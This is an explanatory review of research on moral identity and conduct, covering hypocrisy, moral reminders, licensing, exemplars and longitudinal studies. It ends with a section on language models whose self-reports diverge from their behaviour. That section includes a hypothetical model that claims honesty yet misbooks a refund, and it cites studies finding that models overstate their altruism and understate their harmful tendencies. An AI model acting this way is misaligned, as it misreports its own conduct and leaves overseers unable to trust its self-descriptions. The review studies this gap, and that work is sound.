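Private conduct provides a more direct test, but the coin and computer experiments by Dong and colleagues gave mixed results. The best evidence against pure hypocrisy comes from McCauley and colleagues, who instead measured how strongly students agreed that people should help those in need. In private, students offered the lonely stranger about 2.6 times as many hours for each extra point of agreement, while in public their agreement made little difference. A wish to look good would have produced the opposite pattern. The study measured offers rather than hours worked, but it suggests that some people's moral commitments affect their behavior most when nobody is there to approve.

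Batson's results are also compatible with a real correlation between moral self-image and conduct because, like the overstated hours in Northtown, they mostly concern the average. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015) likewise denies that these experiments show that people care only about appearing to act morally. The experiments do refute the assumption that fair behaviour in plain view is good evidence of a fair motive.

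A decisive study would measure internalization well in advance, randomly assign people to act in public or in private, and compare the correlation between internalization and conduct in the two conditions. If the true correlations were .17 in public and zero in private, researchers would need about 535 people in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, whereas McCauley and colleagues had 280 in total.

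## Experiments with moral reminders, incentives and past deeds

Because researchers can't randomly assign people a moral identity, they randomly vary whether people have it in mind. Aquino and colleagues did this in four experiments, published in 2009, to test their accessibility model, which predicts that moral reminders mainly affect people low in centrality and that rewards for selfishness mainly affect people high in it.

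### The Ten Commandments and a breakfast cereal

In the first experiment, 92 business students in Delaware filled in the internalization subscale at least a day before the laboratory session. At the session, everyone listed the five largest cities in the United States. Half also listed as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember and then saw the full list. The students next ranked five descriptions of who they were at that moment, including "a moral person", "a successful person" and "a student". Finally, they imagined managing a cereal brand and deciding whether to give a cancer charity 25 cents per product sold, which would make their own year-end bonus less likely.

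The results fit the model's predictions. Among students one standard deviation below the average in centrality, those who had recalled the commandments ranked "a moral person" almost one place higher than those who hadn't. Among students one standard deviation above the average, the reminder barely changed the ranking. Students who ranked "a moral person" higher were also more willing to support the charity.

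Aquino and colleagues calculated only the part of the effect that ran through the ranking, but the total effect can be calculated from their published coefficients. The reminder raised willingness to support the charity by about 0.5 standard deviations among students low in centrality and lowered it by about 0.3 among those high in centrality. The model predicts no change in the second group, so the fall does not fit the prediction, though with 92 people it may be chance. Averaged over everyone, the reminder made almost no difference.

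The ranking may also have influenced the later decision. A student who has just put "a moral person" at the top of a list may feel bound to live up to it. Jordan, Mullen and Leliveld (2023), in *The intrapersonal level*, warn that measuring how people see their own morality can change their later behaviour. Both groups did the ranking, so it alone can't have produced the difference between them, but it may have made students feel committed to what had been a passing thought.

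### A prize for paying the lowest salary

The second experiment tested the effect of money. Fifty-five students prepared to play a manager negotiating a starting salary with a job candidate. The candidate wanted to stay in the job for at least two years and would accept less pay in return for a promise of stability. The manager knew that the job would disappear in six months. Half the students heard that whoever negotiated the lowest salary would win $100, and the other half heard that a random draw would decide who got the money. The students said how likely they were to tell the truth if the candidate asked about job security, but they never held the negotiation.

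Students offered the prize for performance ranked "a moral person" lower, and "a clever person" and "a pragmatic person" higher. "A moral person" fell by about one and a half places among students high in moral identity centrality and by less than a tenth of a place among those low in it. By the published coefficients, the prize raised intentions to lie by nearly a standard deviation among students high in centrality and slightly lowered them among those low in it.

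In these results, moral identity predicted honesty only when lying couldn't help a student win the prize. When a random draw decided the prize, a student one standard deviation higher in centrality was about 0.4 standard deviations less inclined to lie. When the prize went to the toughest negotiator, that student was about 0.1 standard deviations more inclined to lie, which is probably no real difference.

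The rankings are weaker evidence about the reason. A student who began to feel clever could move that description up only by moving another down. A student who had already decided to lie might also have been reluctant to rank "a moral person" first, in which case the intention came before the change in self-image.

Aquino and colleagues then ran the negotiation live with 224 students in 112 pairs. They told the candidates to ask about job security and filmed the answers. The prize was $50 or $150. Two assistants who didn't know the managers' moral identity scores classified the replies. Twenty-two per cent of managers lied outright by guaranteeing the job, 19 per cent hedged, 36 per cent refused to answer and 23 per cent told the truth. Lying paid off for the managers, with liars settling on an average salary of $47,776, compared with $51,147 for everyone else.

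Among managers in the upper half on centrality, the odds of lying were about seven and a half times higher when the prize depended on performance. In the lower half, tying the prize to performance made no detectable difference, even though at least 30 of the 55 managers did not lie, which left room for lying to increase. The size of the prize didn't matter.

This is the best of the four experiments because the students told real lies, face to face, but its result is still uncertain. Only about 25 managers lied, and the data are compatible with the prize having multiplied the odds of lying among high scorers by anything from 1.25 to 45. The test of whether centrality changed the effect of the prize only just reached the .05 threshold, and comparing the two halves on outright lying alone gives a p-value of roughly .10. Some students may also have seen bluffing as part of their assigned role.

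### Moral words and a shared account

The fourth experiment combined a reminder with pressure to be selfish. Thirty-three students at the University of Washington did what they thought was a handwriting task. Some copied the nine traits from the SIMI scale four times and wrote a short story about themselves using all nine. The others did the same with words for household objects.

Each student then played 20 rounds of an investment game, supposedly with four others. In every round the player could keep ten points or put them in a joint account, where they were doubled and split equally among all five players. A player who contributed ten points therefore got back four, and the other four players shared 16. The researchers invented the other players' choices, which were mostly to keep their points.

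Writing the moral story led students low in centrality to make about 1.3 more contributions in the first four rounds, but the effect soon vanished. It made no difference at first for students high in centrality. As the other players continued to keep their points, the high-centrality students who had written about household objects gave less and less, while those who had written the moral story kept contributing. By the last four rounds, the gap between these two groups was two contributions out of a possible four.

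| Experiment | Manipulation | Effect on people low in centrality | Effect on people high in centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (92 people) | Recalling the Ten Commandments | 0.5 SD more willing to support the charity | 0.3 SD less willing |
| 2 (55 people) | Prize for a low salary | Intention to lie down 0.15 SD | Intention to lie up 0.95 SD |
| 3 (112 pairs) | Prize for a low salary | Odds of lying 1.2 times as high | Odds of lying 7.5 times as high |
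| 4 (33 people) | Story with moral words | 1.1 more contributions in 20 rounds | 3.9 more contributions in 20 rounds |

In the table, SD stands for standard deviation. The first and last rows seem to contradict each other, since the reminder helped low scorers in one and mostly high scorers in the other. Aquino and colleagues had built an explanation into their predictions. A person high in centrality doesn't need a reminder at the start, but selfish company gradually pushes the moral self out of mind, and the reminder protects it. This is plausible, and would mean that Ruth needs reminding most in an office where everyone else pads their expenses. But it also makes the model harder to disprove, because improvement in either group can now count in its favour, depending on when it happens. The four groups in this experiment had between seven and ten people each, far too few to settle which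 pattern is real.

### The replication that found no effect

Aquino and colleagues borrowed the Ten Commandments reminder from a more famous experiment. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published a study of 229 people who searched grids of numbers for pairs adding up to ten. Some participants kept their worksheets and reported how many grids they had solved, so they could cheat. Those who had first recalled ten books from high school claimed 4.2 grids on average, compared with 3.1 among people who couldn't cheat. Those who had first recalled the Ten Commandments claimed only 2.8, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

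Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment in 25 laboratories for *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, using a protocol the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students from the 19 laboratories that met the entry conditions. Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the commandments claimed on average 0.11 more grids than those who had recalled books, with a margin of error from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The effect was no larger in laboratories with more religious students.

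The replication didn't test the prediction about centrality, because the booklet of tasks contained no measure of moral identity. Under the accessibility model, reminders improve the conduct of people low in centrality and don't affect the rest, so average conduct should improve. A reminder could in principle improve some people and worsen others, leaving the average unchanged, and the coefficients from the cereal experiment look rather like that, but this explanation is inconsistent with the model.

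A more serious problem is that the students in the replication hardly cheated. Among those who had recalled books, students who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than students who couldn't, compared with 1.16 in the original, and even that difference could be due to chance. If both halves of the sample cheated equally and recalling the commandments had stopped all cheating in the half lower in centrality, the average would have fallen by less than 0.08 grids, which is too little for the data to rule out. Verschuere and colleagues showed that repeating the original procedure doesn't reproduce the result, but they learned little about what a reminder does where cheating is common.

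Of the 2009 experiments, the cereal study is the most doubtful, because it used the same reminder as the experiment that failed to replicate, on fewer people. The replication doesn't refute it, though, because the cereal study measured charity instead of cheating and included its own check that the reminder brought morality to mind. The two negotiation experiments used no reminder, but they were small. Their finding that money makes people with a strong moral identity less honest needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

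### Good deeds that lead to worse ones

Experiments with the story-writing task have produced conflicting results. Aquino and colleagues reported that it made people more cooperative, while in the same year Sachdeva and colleagues reported that it made people give less to charity. Blanken and colleagues repeated Sachdeva's experiment in 2014 and found no effect. The conflict makes some sense, because writing about your own kindness can remind you to be kind or reassure you that you already are.

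Research on past deeds has the same ambiguity. After giving blood in the morning, Martin may be more honest in the afternoon, which psychologists call moral consistency, or less honest, as if the donation excused some dishonesty, which they call moral licensing. In the study that made licensing famous, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) found that people who had been given a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were then more likely than others to express a discriminatory preference in an imaginary hiring decision. The effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but it was only 0.15 when many laboratories repeated the study.

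*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, pooled 217 results from studies with 31,242 participants. Each result came from comparing people who had done, remembered or imagined a good deed with a control group. Earlier reviews had included only studies whose researchers expected licensing, which biased the evidence towards finding it. This review also included studies whose researchers did not expect licensing, and the average effect was close to zero.

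Consistency appeared reliably in only one kind of experiment, the foot-in-the-door study, in which someone agrees to a small request for help and then receives a bigger one. In one such experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The average effect in foot-in-the-door studies was 0.44 standard deviations. Licensing appeared when researchers measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, and its average effect was 0.25 standard deviations. That figure is doubtful because two methods of correcting for missing studies reduced it to about zero.

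Ferguson and colleagues also tested Daniel Effron and Paul Conway's proposal that a good deed leads to more good deeds when it makes people think about their moral identity, and to licensing when it makes them think only about the deed. The results were in the predicted direction, but the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. The test was crude because it sorted published studies by what their participants probably had in mind, so the proposal may still be right. But it has little support so far, and Blasi's theory depends on this version of consistency.

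### Who knows about the good deed

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, tested whether moral licensing depends on being observed. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared studies in which someone could see what participants did with studies in which nobody could. They measured licensing with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The last column below converts the corrected figure into the probability that a randomly chosen person who has just done a good deed would behave less well than a randomly chosen person who hasn't.

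| Setting | *g* | *g* after correction for publication bias | Worse conduct after a good deed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.65 | 0.51 | 64 times in 100 |
| Unobserved | 0.13 | −0.01 | 50 times in 100 |

This points to reputation because licensing should be at least as strong in private as in public if it comes from an inner moral account or from self-signalling. Suppose Martin feels that giving blood earns him moral credit, which he can use to excuse keeping a refund. He knows he gave blood whether or not a colleague noticed the plaster on his arm, so the credit should be the same either way. A secret donation might even earn more, since he can't suspect himself of having done it for praise.

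If licensing depends on reputation instead, it should occur only when others are watching, as it did in the corrected figures. Colleagues who saw Martin's plaster already think well of him, so another good deed would improve their opinion only a little. If nobody saw it, another good deed would help his reputation as much as before.

The evidence is weaker than the contrast in the table suggests. The observed group contains only 11 results, from 546 people, and the margin of error for the corrected figure runs from zero to 0.79. Nobody randomly assigned the studies to be observed or unobserved, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Unobserved studies that researchers ran in person also showed some licensing, with an effect of 0.25 before correction. Rotella and colleagues therefore regard the case for reputation as strong but the case against an inner account as inconclusive.

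An audience can't be the whole explanation, either. In foot-in-the-door studies, the person asking for help knows whether the participant agreed, and one good deed usually leads to another. Perhaps refusing a second request to someone's face would undo the good impression made by accepting the first, while a slightly biased hiring decision would not.

In *Symbolic Moral Self-Completion*, Susewind and Walkowitz (2020) compared good deeds that other people knew about with private ones within one experiment. In their first study, 180 students at a German university chose which improvements to campus life they wanted to support. One group had mostly public-spirited options, such as better access for people with disabilities. Some students handed their choices to the experimenter, who read them aloud, and others put them in a sealed envelope. Later, the researchers asked everyone to stay and solve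 puzzles for them without pay. Students who had supported good causes solved an average of 6.7 puzzles if their choices had been read aloud and 11.3 if their choices had been kept private.

In the second study, 125 participants could give up 20 cents so that UNICEF would receive €2, and about 96 per cent did. The experimenter recorded some participants' choices in front of them, while others chose privately. The first group later solved 21.5 puzzles and the second group 29.1. Both results were close to the .05 threshold, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

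Neither study had a group that did nothing beforehand, so recognition may have made people try less hard, or doing good unnoticed may have made them try harder. Results from the first study slightly favour the second explanation. Other students in that study had mostly self-serving options, such as a faster personal route to campus, and those who chose privately solved 6.5 puzzles. Students whose good deed had been recognised solved almost the same number, 6.7, so the unrecognised do-gooders were the group that differed.

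Susewind and Walkowitz explain their participants' behaviour with self-completion theory, which holds that people pursue an identity as a goal and feel they have reached it only when others acknowledge it. Recognition would then matter because it changes how people see themselves. Susewind and Walkowitz doubt that participants were trying to impress anyone, arguing that people managing an impression would have stayed consistent while the experimenter was watching. But Bénabou and Tirole's image model doesn't predict this, because in it a good reputation reduces the reward for further good deeds. The experimenters also individually collected the students who wanted to leave, so someone whose earlier kindness had gone unseen still had a reason to look helpful.

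Changing the audience between the two tasks can help to separate these accounts. Someone who wants to impress the experimenter has to start again with a new one, but someone who already feels like a good person does not. In 2001, Monin and Miller found licensing even when a different experimenter received the second response. That favours an effect on self-image, but the experiment was small, and licensing in their hiring task has since turned out to be much weaker than they reported. Researchers could also measure moral self-image between the two tasks, but Jordan, Mullen and Leliveld warn that the measurement itself may change what people do next.

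### After a lie

These pooled results do not show whether people with a strong moral identity are more or less prone to licensing, because neither team compared people by their moral identity scores. There is more evidence on how such people respond to their own misconduct. The negotiation experiments did not answer this question. Aquino and colleagues wondered whether managers high in centrality who had lied for the prize would feel especially bad or would try especially hard to excuse themselves.

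Mulder and Aquino (2013), in *The role of moral identity in the aftermath of dishonesty*, reasoned that a lie threatens a person's view of herself as honest, and that she can restore it by behaving well afterwards but will do so only if being moral is central to who she is. Their three studies supported this reasoning. In Carter's survey, students with a high moral identity had felt worse after failing to do the right thing. Mulder and Aquino add that such people then act to repair their self-image.

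Excuses also seem to matter less for people with a strong moral identity. Explaining a misdeed away makes the next one easier, and Mulder and van Dijk (2020) found in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* that this contributed more to repeated, escalating misconduct among people with a weak moral identity than among those with a strong one. Suppose Ruth has a strong moral identity and Martin a weak one, and both keep a refund and decide that the supplier should have checked its payments. We would expect Martin to be more likely than Ruth to keep the next one for that reason.

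This is some of the better evidence that moral identity does more than describe past conduct. If it only summarised how someone usually behaves, a person who had just lied would have no special reason to behave unusually well. But people can repair their self-image without repairing the harm. Someone who had cheated a supplier out of £600 might feel honest again after a generous gift to a food bank, without repaying the supplier. Ferguson and colleagues also pooled 132 results on what people do after a bad deed, and found that people reliably made up for it only in studies that measured good behaviour, such as helping or giving. They did not reliably commit fewer bad acts.

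## Moral exemplars and studies that follow people over time

Most experiments on moral identity last about an hour, and behaving well in them means giving up a few dollars or doing some dull arithmetic. Running a homeless shelter for twenty years demands far more. Some psychologists have therefore interviewed *moral exemplars*, people known for exceptional moral conduct, about how they see themselves. Others have measured moral identity and behaviour repeatedly in ordinary people to find out whether one predicts later changes in the other.

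### Activists, volunteers and rescuers

In the best-known study of moral exemplars, published in 1992, Colby and Damon interviewed 23 American activists whom experts had nominated for their long and extraordinary moral commitment. Dawson (2021), in *Examining Moral Identity from Multiple Perspectives in Order to Promote Its Development*, notes that the activists spontaneously showed a strong moral identity and that their sense of self was closely tied to their morality. But Walker (2006), in *Moral Personality Exemplified*, points out that Colby and Damon had no comparison group and no objective method of analysis. Ordinary parents might also describe themselves in moral terms if someone asked about the best thing they had ever done.

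In 1995, Daniel Hart and Suzanne Fegley added a comparison group, studying 15 African American and Latin American adolescents with an exceptional record of caring for others and 15 similar adolescents without one. The carers described themselves more often in terms of moral traits and goals, and their ideals and parents figured more in how they saw themselves. Their moral reasoning was no more advanced. This is close to what Hart and Damon had claimed, since the two groups differed in self-image and conduct but not in judgment. But with 15 people in each group, Hart and Fegley could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, so they may have missed a smaller advantage in the carers' moral reasoning.

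Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer published a larger comparison in 2007. They recruited 50 Canadians who had recently received a national award, 25 for risking their lives to save someone and 25 for exceptional care of others, and matched them with 50 people of similar background. Everyone filled in a personality questionnaire, listed their goals and told their life story, including its main chapters, eight important events and a difficult moral conflict. The researchers coded the stories for *agency* (achievement and power), *communion* (closeness and care), optimism, *redemption* (bad events leading to good ones) and what people recalled of their early relationships.

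According to Walker, life stories distinguished exemplars from other people better than traits or goals did. Both brave and caring exemplars told more optimistic stories, with more redemption and more advantages in early life. The brave exemplars had less distinctive personalities than the caring ones, which Walker attributes to the powerful situation that prompts a single rescue. Similarly, pooled studies suggest that moral identity predicts habits better than it predicts single acts.

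Walker also reports that personality measures "dramatically improved" the prediction of who was an exemplar, compared with moral reasoning alone. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because the study used about 14 measures for 100 people. Even if all the measures were unrelated to exemplary conduct and to each other, there would be an even chance that at least one passed the .05 threshold. The study also didn't measure moral identity centrality, so it supports Damon and Hart's claim only indirectly.

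### Ambition in the service of others

Walker and Frimer found more agency as well as more communion in the exemplars' stories, although we might expect exemplars to have unusually little personal ambition. The caring exemplars even listed more goals concerned with power than the brave ones did.

A man who is ruthless at work and devoted to his daughters could score high on both themes without connecting them. In 2011, Frimer, Walker and colleagues looked for that connection in the life stories and goal lists of 25 people who had received a national award for volunteering and 25 matched controls. The award winners connected the two themes more often. A person would do this, for example, if she fought for a seat on a hospital board to get poor patients treated.

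A year later, Frimer and colleagues compared the speeches and writings of famous moral figures with those of equally influential people with less moral reputations. The moral figures again combined agency with communion, while the others expressed ambition with little concern for other people. Speeches are a doubtful guide to motives because politicians have good reason to sound caring, but the less moral leaders had the same reason and sounded less caring.

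These findings are relevant to the charge that having a moral identity is self-indulgent. If Ruth's own ambitions include treating suppliers fairly, she doesn't have to choose between serving herself and serving them, and she has less to overcome each time a refund arrives.

### Interviewed after the medal

The researchers chose exemplars for their conduct and interviewed them afterwards, so the exemplars' self-image may be a result of what they did. Someone who has spent thirty years feeding people may think of herself as caring because of that work and the recognition she received for it. A third factor, such as a secure childhood, could also have produced both the conduct and the self-image.

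Biased memory makes this harder to sort out. Stanley and De Brigard (2019) argue that people tend to forget their own wrongdoing, and that they compare the misdeeds they do remember with older ones so that they seem to have improved. We would expect people who remember this way to tell stories of redemption. The matched controls presumably have the same bias, so it can't explain the difference between the groups unless exemplars have more of it. They might, since winning an award gives people a reason to look back for the roots of their goodness.

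Walker (2023) asks whether an exemplar's character plays a causal role or is merely a by-product. He suggests checking whether a distinctive character emerges from the data, and describes work with William Dunlop and Kyle Matsuba that grouped people by personality profile to see whether exemplars ended up together. Young adult exemplars were strongly distinct from their matched controls, mostly because of stronger motivation and more advanced social thinking. This makes it less likely that researchers saw a pattern only because they knew where to look. It doesn't settle the direction of causation, because years of service could just as well have produced the distinctive personality.

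Starting from exemplars can also make a self-image look more predictive than it is. Suppose one person in a thousand is an exemplar, and that 80 per cent of exemplars but only 20 per cent of other people say that morality is central to who they are. In a town of 10,000, eight exemplars and 1,998 others would say so. Exemplars are four times as likely to say it, but only about one in 250 of the people who say it is an exemplar.

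### The watched self

People's accounts of their own motives also depend on how researchers ask. Dan McAdams describes three layers of the self in *The Psychological Self as Actor, Agent, and Author*. As *actors*, people perform social roles. As *agents*, they pursue goals, and as *authors*, from adolescence onward, they turn their lives into stories with a purpose. Frimer, Schaefer and Oakes (2014) used the first two layers to explain why people seem moral on questionnaires and selfish elsewhere.

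*Abstractly ideal concretely selfish*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about their paper, quotes the reasoning. Rating a list of goals is like watching a video of yourself playing basketball, so it brings out the actor, who wants a good reputation. Describing your life in your own words is more like playing the game, which brings out the agent. In the first of three studies, people speaking as actors said their goals served themselves and others about equally, while people speaking as agents mostly described goals that helped themselves. The gap appeared in both individualist and collectivist cultures but was larger in individualist ones.

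In the second study, other participants role-played a very generous or very selfish person. Actors' goals resembled those of the generous characters, and agents' goals resembled those of the selfish ones. In the third study, participants called the agent's motives more realistic and the actor's more idealistic.

The third study also suggests that an imagined audience may not fully explain the gap. Agents' goals became more moral when the researchers asked them to think idealistically, and actors' goals became more selfish when the researchers asked them to be realistic. Some of the original gap may therefore come from the difference between hopes and plans. The amount of detail a question asks for could matter too. A nurse may rate helping people as very important to her but talk mainly about practical matters, such as parking, when asked to describe her Tuesday.

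The SIMI scale is a rating scale, so on this account it mostly records the actor. Like Batson's hypocrisy studies, this is a good reason to distrust how high people score, though not necessarily how they rank against each other. The account also makes the exemplars' stories more impressive, because the exemplars expressed more communion than the controls even though talking about their lives in their own words should have made them sound more selfish. But a life-story interview draws on McAdams's author as well as his agent, and people can flatter themselves when they tell their own story.

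### Which comes first

Researchers can get closer to the direction of causation by measuring identity and conduct in the same people at least twice. In a *cross-lagged* study, they ask whether identity now predicts conduct later, beyond what conduct now already predicts, and then ask the same question the other way round. With two measures, the coefficient for identity is

β = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ (1 − r₂²)

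Here r₁ is the correlation between identity now and conduct later, r₂ is the correlation between identity and conduct now, and r₃ is the correlation between conduct now and conduct later. A β of .10 means that if two people behave equally well now, the one who is one standard deviation higher in identity is expected to behave 0.10 standard deviations better later.

Bäker (2023), in *Stability and cross-lagged relations among callous-unemotional traits, moral identity, moral emotion attribution*, followed 130 German adolescents from spring 2020 to spring 2021. They rated the importance of moral traits and reported their own rule-breaking and aggression. Moral identity in the first year correlated −.19 with misbehaviour that year and −.13 with misbehaviour in the second. Misbehaviour in the first year correlated .60 with misbehaviour in the second. Controlling for first-year misbehaviour, the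 standardized regression coefficient for moral identity is (−.13 + .19 × .60) ÷ (1 − .19²), or about −.02, so moral identity adds almost nothing to the prediction of later misbehaviour. The same calculation in the other direction gives −.09, a slight sign that misbehaviour weakens moral identity.

Bäker's full model also included callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and empathy, and how good or bad the adolescents thought someone would feel after hurting another person or refusing to help. In this model, the coefficient from moral identity to later misbehaviour was −.08 and the coefficient from misbehaviour to later moral identity was .06, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Callousness predicted a weaker moral identity a year later (−.35) but not more misbehaviour, so the study doesn't establish that callousness is a third factor influencing both identity and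 conduct, although it is an obvious candidate.

Bäker suggests that behaviour shapes morality and not the reverse. The results support this for moral emotions but not for moral identity. Adolescents who misbehaved more went on to expect wrongdoers to feel better about what they had done (.27). The sample was small, and a rough calculation puts the effect of moral identity on later misbehaviour anywhere between −.24 and .08. The first survey had 750 students, but Bäker could match only 130 across the two years, partly because many hadn't given their full names, which students who misbehave may be less willing to do.

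*Reciprocal Relationships Between Moral Competence and Externalizing Behavior in Junior Secondary Students*, a three-wave study in Hong Kong, found effects in both directions. It measured moral competence, defined by virtues, rather than moral identity. It also measured both problem behaviour and the intention to engage in it, and the Hong Kong coefficients in the table are for intention.

| Study | Moral measure → later conduct | Conduct → later moral measure |
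|---|---|---|
| Germany: moral identity and misbehaviour | −.08 (not significant) | .06 (not significant) |
| Hong Kong, first to second wave: moral competence and intended misbehaviour | −.10 | −.06 |
| Hong Kong, second to third wave | −.10 | −.04 |

The Hong Kong coefficients are small, but the effects could add up over time. If a student stayed one standard deviation above average in moral competence, and 60 per cent of any change in intentions carried over to the next wave, the effect on intentions would eventually reach .10 ÷ (1 − .6), or .25 standard deviations.

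They could also come entirely from a third factor. Suppose a strict upbringing makes moral identity and good conduct correlate at .2, whether researchers measure them in the same year or a year apart, and neither affects the other. If conduct correlates .6 with itself from year to year, the formula gives (.2 − .2 × .6) ÷ (1 − .2²), or .08, which is nearly as large as the Hong Kong figure. Cross-lagged studies rule out a third factor only if its influence runs entirely through current conduct, and an upbringing continues to influence people after the first questionnaire.

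Dawson also describes a study of adolescents in which the importance of moral ideals was related to community involvement at two points, two years apart. This suggests that the relation is dependable, but the two correlations don't show whether the ideals or the involvement came first.

With young children, psychologists can watch behaviour instead of relying on the children's reports. *I help therefore I am* (Soeldner, 2024) describes a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews in advance. Researchers interviewed children about their moral self-concept at ages 4, 5 and 6, and observed their helping, sharing and comforting in a laboratory. Self-concept and behaviour were related over time for comforting, but not for helping or sharing.

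In another project with three rounds of observation, Regina Sticker expected children first to form a view of themselves from their own behaviour and later to act in keeping with it. The first effect was only marginal. The second appeared for sharing, where children's view of themselves in the second round predicted how they shared in the third. The other project had found a link for comforting but not for sharing. With three kinds of behaviour to test, an isolated positive result may be chance. *Moral self-concept in kindergarten predicts better social skills in early school years* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which children's self-concept predicted their social and emotional skills and vice versa, but those skills include regulating emotions as well as treating people well.

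Together, these studies are compatible with a small influence in each direction, but none of them shows that a moral identity changes later conduct.

### From one day to the next

Diaries can show whether people's moral identity varies along with their behaviour from day to day. In one diary study, 138 people, most of them women, rated the importance of being honest, fair and caring once a day for 50 days. Stable differences between people accounted for 64 per cent of the variation, and day-to-day changes, including random error, accounted for the other 36 per cent. Ratings from two days would therefore correlate at about .64. Moral identity is partly stable but also varies from day to day, so a researcher who measures it only once will catch some people on an unusual day.

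Christy (2016) reports four studies with 1,177 people on how well people feel they know themselves. In the diary study, people felt they knew themselves better on days when they behaved more morally. In experiments, thinking about immoral behaviour reduced people's sense of self-knowledge. The results generally held after adjustment for self-esteem. Perhaps people treat a bad deed as out of character, which would protect their moral self-image. If Martin keeps the £600 and feels "not quite myself" that evening, he can go on thinking of himself as honest.

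Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, in *Morality in everyday life*, repeatedly asked 1,252 people about moral and immoral acts as they went about their lives. They found evidence of moral contagion, in which people who have been treated well go on to treat others well, and of moral licensing. The licensing result is harder to dismiss as a laboratory artefact than the results of the hiring experiments, but the researchers didn't assign the good deeds, so something other than licensing could explain it. For example, someone who helps a neighbour in the morning may do less in the afternoon because she is tired.

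### Where a moral identity comes from

If moral identity affects conduct, even slightly, it matters what produces it. Dawson used data from the Civic Purpose Project, which followed young people for two years. The best predictor of moral identity at the end of that period was ethnic identity, followed by school climate and support from school and neighbourhood. Belonging to a group may give young people a sense of who they are and a set of obligations.

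For adults, Xu and colleagues look at personality and the workplace in their pooled analysis. They expect employees to take on the values of ethical leaders by imitating them. That is plausible, but people with a strong moral identity may also seek out ethical employers and leave unethical ones. They also cite a study in which narcissists scored higher on moral identity, and suggest that displaying morality is a good way to win admiration. If so, some people score high because they want to be admired, and that motive gives us little reason to expect them to be honest in private.

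An experiment that tries to strengthen moral identity avoids the problem that people choose their own employers. Dawson describes a study by Cristina Neesham and Jun Gu in which students reflected on a different moral trait each week for nine weeks and wrote about themselves using it. Their moral judgments became more intense. This doesn't show that their conduct would have improved, since Martin already judged that keeping the refund was wrong.

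## What language models say about their values and what they do

Suppose the accounts office gives Ruth's and Martin's work to a language model that can use software, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. When the manager asks whether it is honest, the model answers that honesty matters to it a great deal. A week later it finds the supplier's second refund and books it as miscellaneous income. If a person did this, we would suspect a lie or a lapse, but the model's answer may never have been connected to how it keeps the books.

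### Why the two can come apart

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including a lot of writing about helpful, honest AI assistants. They then post-train it using example answers, people's ratings and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Raters will probably prefer "I try to be honest" to "I cut corners", so the model learns to describe itself that way. It may learn bookkeeping from quite different examples, which a grader scored on whether the accounts balanced, so nothing in the training forces its bookkeeping to match its description of itself.

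Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave six models standard personality questionnaires before and after post-training. After post-training, they rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied 40 to 45 per cent less. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the internal directions that change a model's self-reported risk-taking are largely separate from those that change its risky behaviour.

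*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model's self-description may still match its behavior. Some stable feature of the model may shape both, or the self-description may still be in the text the model is working from and influence what it does next. The students who ranked "a moral person" first before deciding about the cereal charity may have been influenced by their ranking in a similar way. Only the first kind of match would help a manager use an interview with the model to predict how it will handle the accounts later, when the interview is no longer in that text.

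### How far models overstate their virtues

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) gave 24 models a 15-item altruism questionnaire and 17 choices between two options, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it. The models' self-reported altruism averaged 77.5 per cent, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time on average. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with self-reported altruism of 89 per cent and altruistic choices 56 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the altruistic option 85 per cent of the time, slightly above its self-reported 81 per cent.

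The two averages aren't directly comparable. The 77.5 per cent is an average rating of 5.65 out of 7, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. It measures how strongly the models agreed that they were generous, not how often they predicted they would give away the $100. Andric also told the models that they were advising a friend, so their choices were recommendations to somebody else.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements about traits such as empathy and impulsiveness into 2,262 requests for advice. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking it, while all ten people who judged the case preferred to wait. To compare advice with self-reports, the researchers used only scenarios on which people disagreed. All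 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This comparison has the same weakness as the altruism study, because a model that recommends the impulsive option in 55 per cent of such scenarios is not especially reckless.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) avoided the problem of mismatched scales by asking models to estimate how often they would do something, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and how often "capable AI agents in general" would do it. For harmful behaviours, the models' estimates were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general. This bias is similar to that of the students who overestimated their own voting far more than their classmates' voting.

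### Whether self-descriptions distinguish between models

As the food bank workers in Northtown showed, everyone can overclaim and still be ranked accurately by their claims. Among Andric's 24 models, claimed altruism correlated .36 with chosen altruism, but the margin of error ran from −.04 to .66, so the true relation could be strong or absent. The models also took a version of the Implicit Association Test, in which they sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into other-interest and self-interest. This version didn't measure reaction times, so it mainly tested whether models know which words go with altruism. Scores correlated .22 with altruistic choices. In a pilot with eight models, that correlation was −.63, which shows that results from so few models can be misleading.

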